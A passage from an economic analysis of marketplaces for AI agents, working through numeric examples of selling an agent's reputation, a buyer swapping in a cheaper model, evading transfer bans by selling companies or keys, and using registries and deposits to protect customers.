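A licence can even keep a retiring seller honest. Suppose the buyer pays the seller a royalty each round, starting in the next round, but only while the parent's record remains clean. A royalty of 0.45 per round is worth 4.05 to the seller, slightly more than the 4 it would gain by cheating its last customer. The buyer keeps 0.55 of its profit of 1 per round, so its future income falls from 9 to 4.95. That is still more than the 4.45 it would gain by cheating and not paying that round's royalty, but the margin is small enough that the buyer would cheat if it could restart cheaply under another name.

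### A sale of 500 good jobs

Suppose an agent has completed 500 jobs, all well. As before, each job sells for 5, costs the agent 4, and is worth 6 to the customer. Another operator buys the agent and replaces its model with one that costs only 1 per job and does good work 70 per cent of the time. The operator now earns 4 per job instead of 1. A customer receives work worth 4.2 on average, and so loses 0.8 instead of gaining 1. No single bad result excludes the agent, because poor work is not proof of cheating.

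| | Free transfer | Transfer marked in the record | No transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the next client sees | 500 good jobs out of 500 | 500 good jobs by the previous owner's system, none by the new one | An agent with no history |
| Jobs before the results look too poor | About 625 | About 10 | About 10 |
| Clients' total loss by then | 500 | 8 | 8 |
| Useful information that clients lose | Who did the work, and with what model | None, if the owner declares every change | The old results, even if the buyer keeps the old model |

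Customers should hire the agent only if it does good work at least five times in six. Under free transfer, the old results keep its overall success rate above that level for about 625 more jobs. The new operator earns 4 on each job, and the discounted value of these earnings at the start is almost 40. An honest buyer would pay at most 4.69 for the same name, so under free transfer the best records will probably go to the buyers who will do the most damage with them.

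If the registry records the sale and the change of model, customers can judge the new agent by its own work. After ten jobs, there is only a 15 per cent chance that its results will make it seem worth hiring. Customers lose about 8 in total if they pay for all ten jobs in advance, and less if they pay only after checking the work.

A ban on transfers gives customers the same protection against this buyer, but when a buyer keeps the original model, customers needlessly have to test a system that has already done 500 good jobs. A ban also leaves a retiring seller with no name to sell, so the seller may cheat its last customer out of 5, far less than the 500 that customers lose in the first column. If one cheated customer per retirement were the only harm from a ban, it would be better than free transfer once more than one sale in a hundred went to a buyer like this one.

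The original operator could have switched to the cheaper model without selling anything, so the registry needs to mark changes of model as well as changes of owner.

### Selling an agent in spite of a ban

An operator can get around a ban on transfers by selling the company that owns the agent, since the registry then has no transfer to record. A marketplace can require operators to report any change of control, as lenders often do with borrowers, but it may not find out about a sale that the operator conceals.

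Software offers other ways to sell control. TAP accepts accounts that several people control jointly and accounts that are programs. The identity cannot leave such an account, but the people who control the account can change. An operator can also name the buyer as a delegated operator, or give the buyer its secret key, in which case outsiders cannot tell whether the buyer or the seller signed a message.

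Secret sales of keys favour dishonest buyers, because the seller may keep a copy of the key and misuse it later. That risk is serious for an honest buyer who plans to use the name for years, but hardly matters to a cheat who will use it once. If there is a 1 per cent chance each round that the seller ruins the name, an honest buyer would pay 4.30 for it instead of 4.69. A cheat would still pay 4.49, outbidding the honest buyer. A ban that operators can easily evade may therefore leave customers worse off than a market in which honest buyers can get secure ownership.

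The best defence is to hold the old operator responsible until it declares the sale. If the operator runs nine other agents and customers would abandon them all after one entry for cheating, a secret buyer who cheats costs the operator 81. Selling the key for 4.49 is then not worthwhile if the buyer is more than about 6 per cent likely to cheat. The rule also gives an honest seller a reason to declare the sale, because declaring it ends the seller's responsibility for what the buyer does.

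This does not deter an operator closing its last agent, because it has no other income to lose. A marketplace can instead hold a deposit of 5 from each operator and return it only after the agent has closed and customers have reported on its final jobs. The seller would lose the deposit if a secret buyer cheated, so it would not sell the key to a known cheat for 4.49. The deposit also removes the temptation to cheat the last customer, as a resale price would otherwise do. It works even when somebody sells the whole company, because the deposit belongs to the company and the new owner would lose it by cheating.

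The deposit has to be larger if a buyer can steal more than 5 before anybody notices, such as by running a hundred copies of the agent at once. The marketplace can keep the deposit affordable by limiting how many unfinished jobs an agent may have. A deposit of 5 costs an honest operator 1.5 in total at the 3 per cent interest assumed earlier for stakes.
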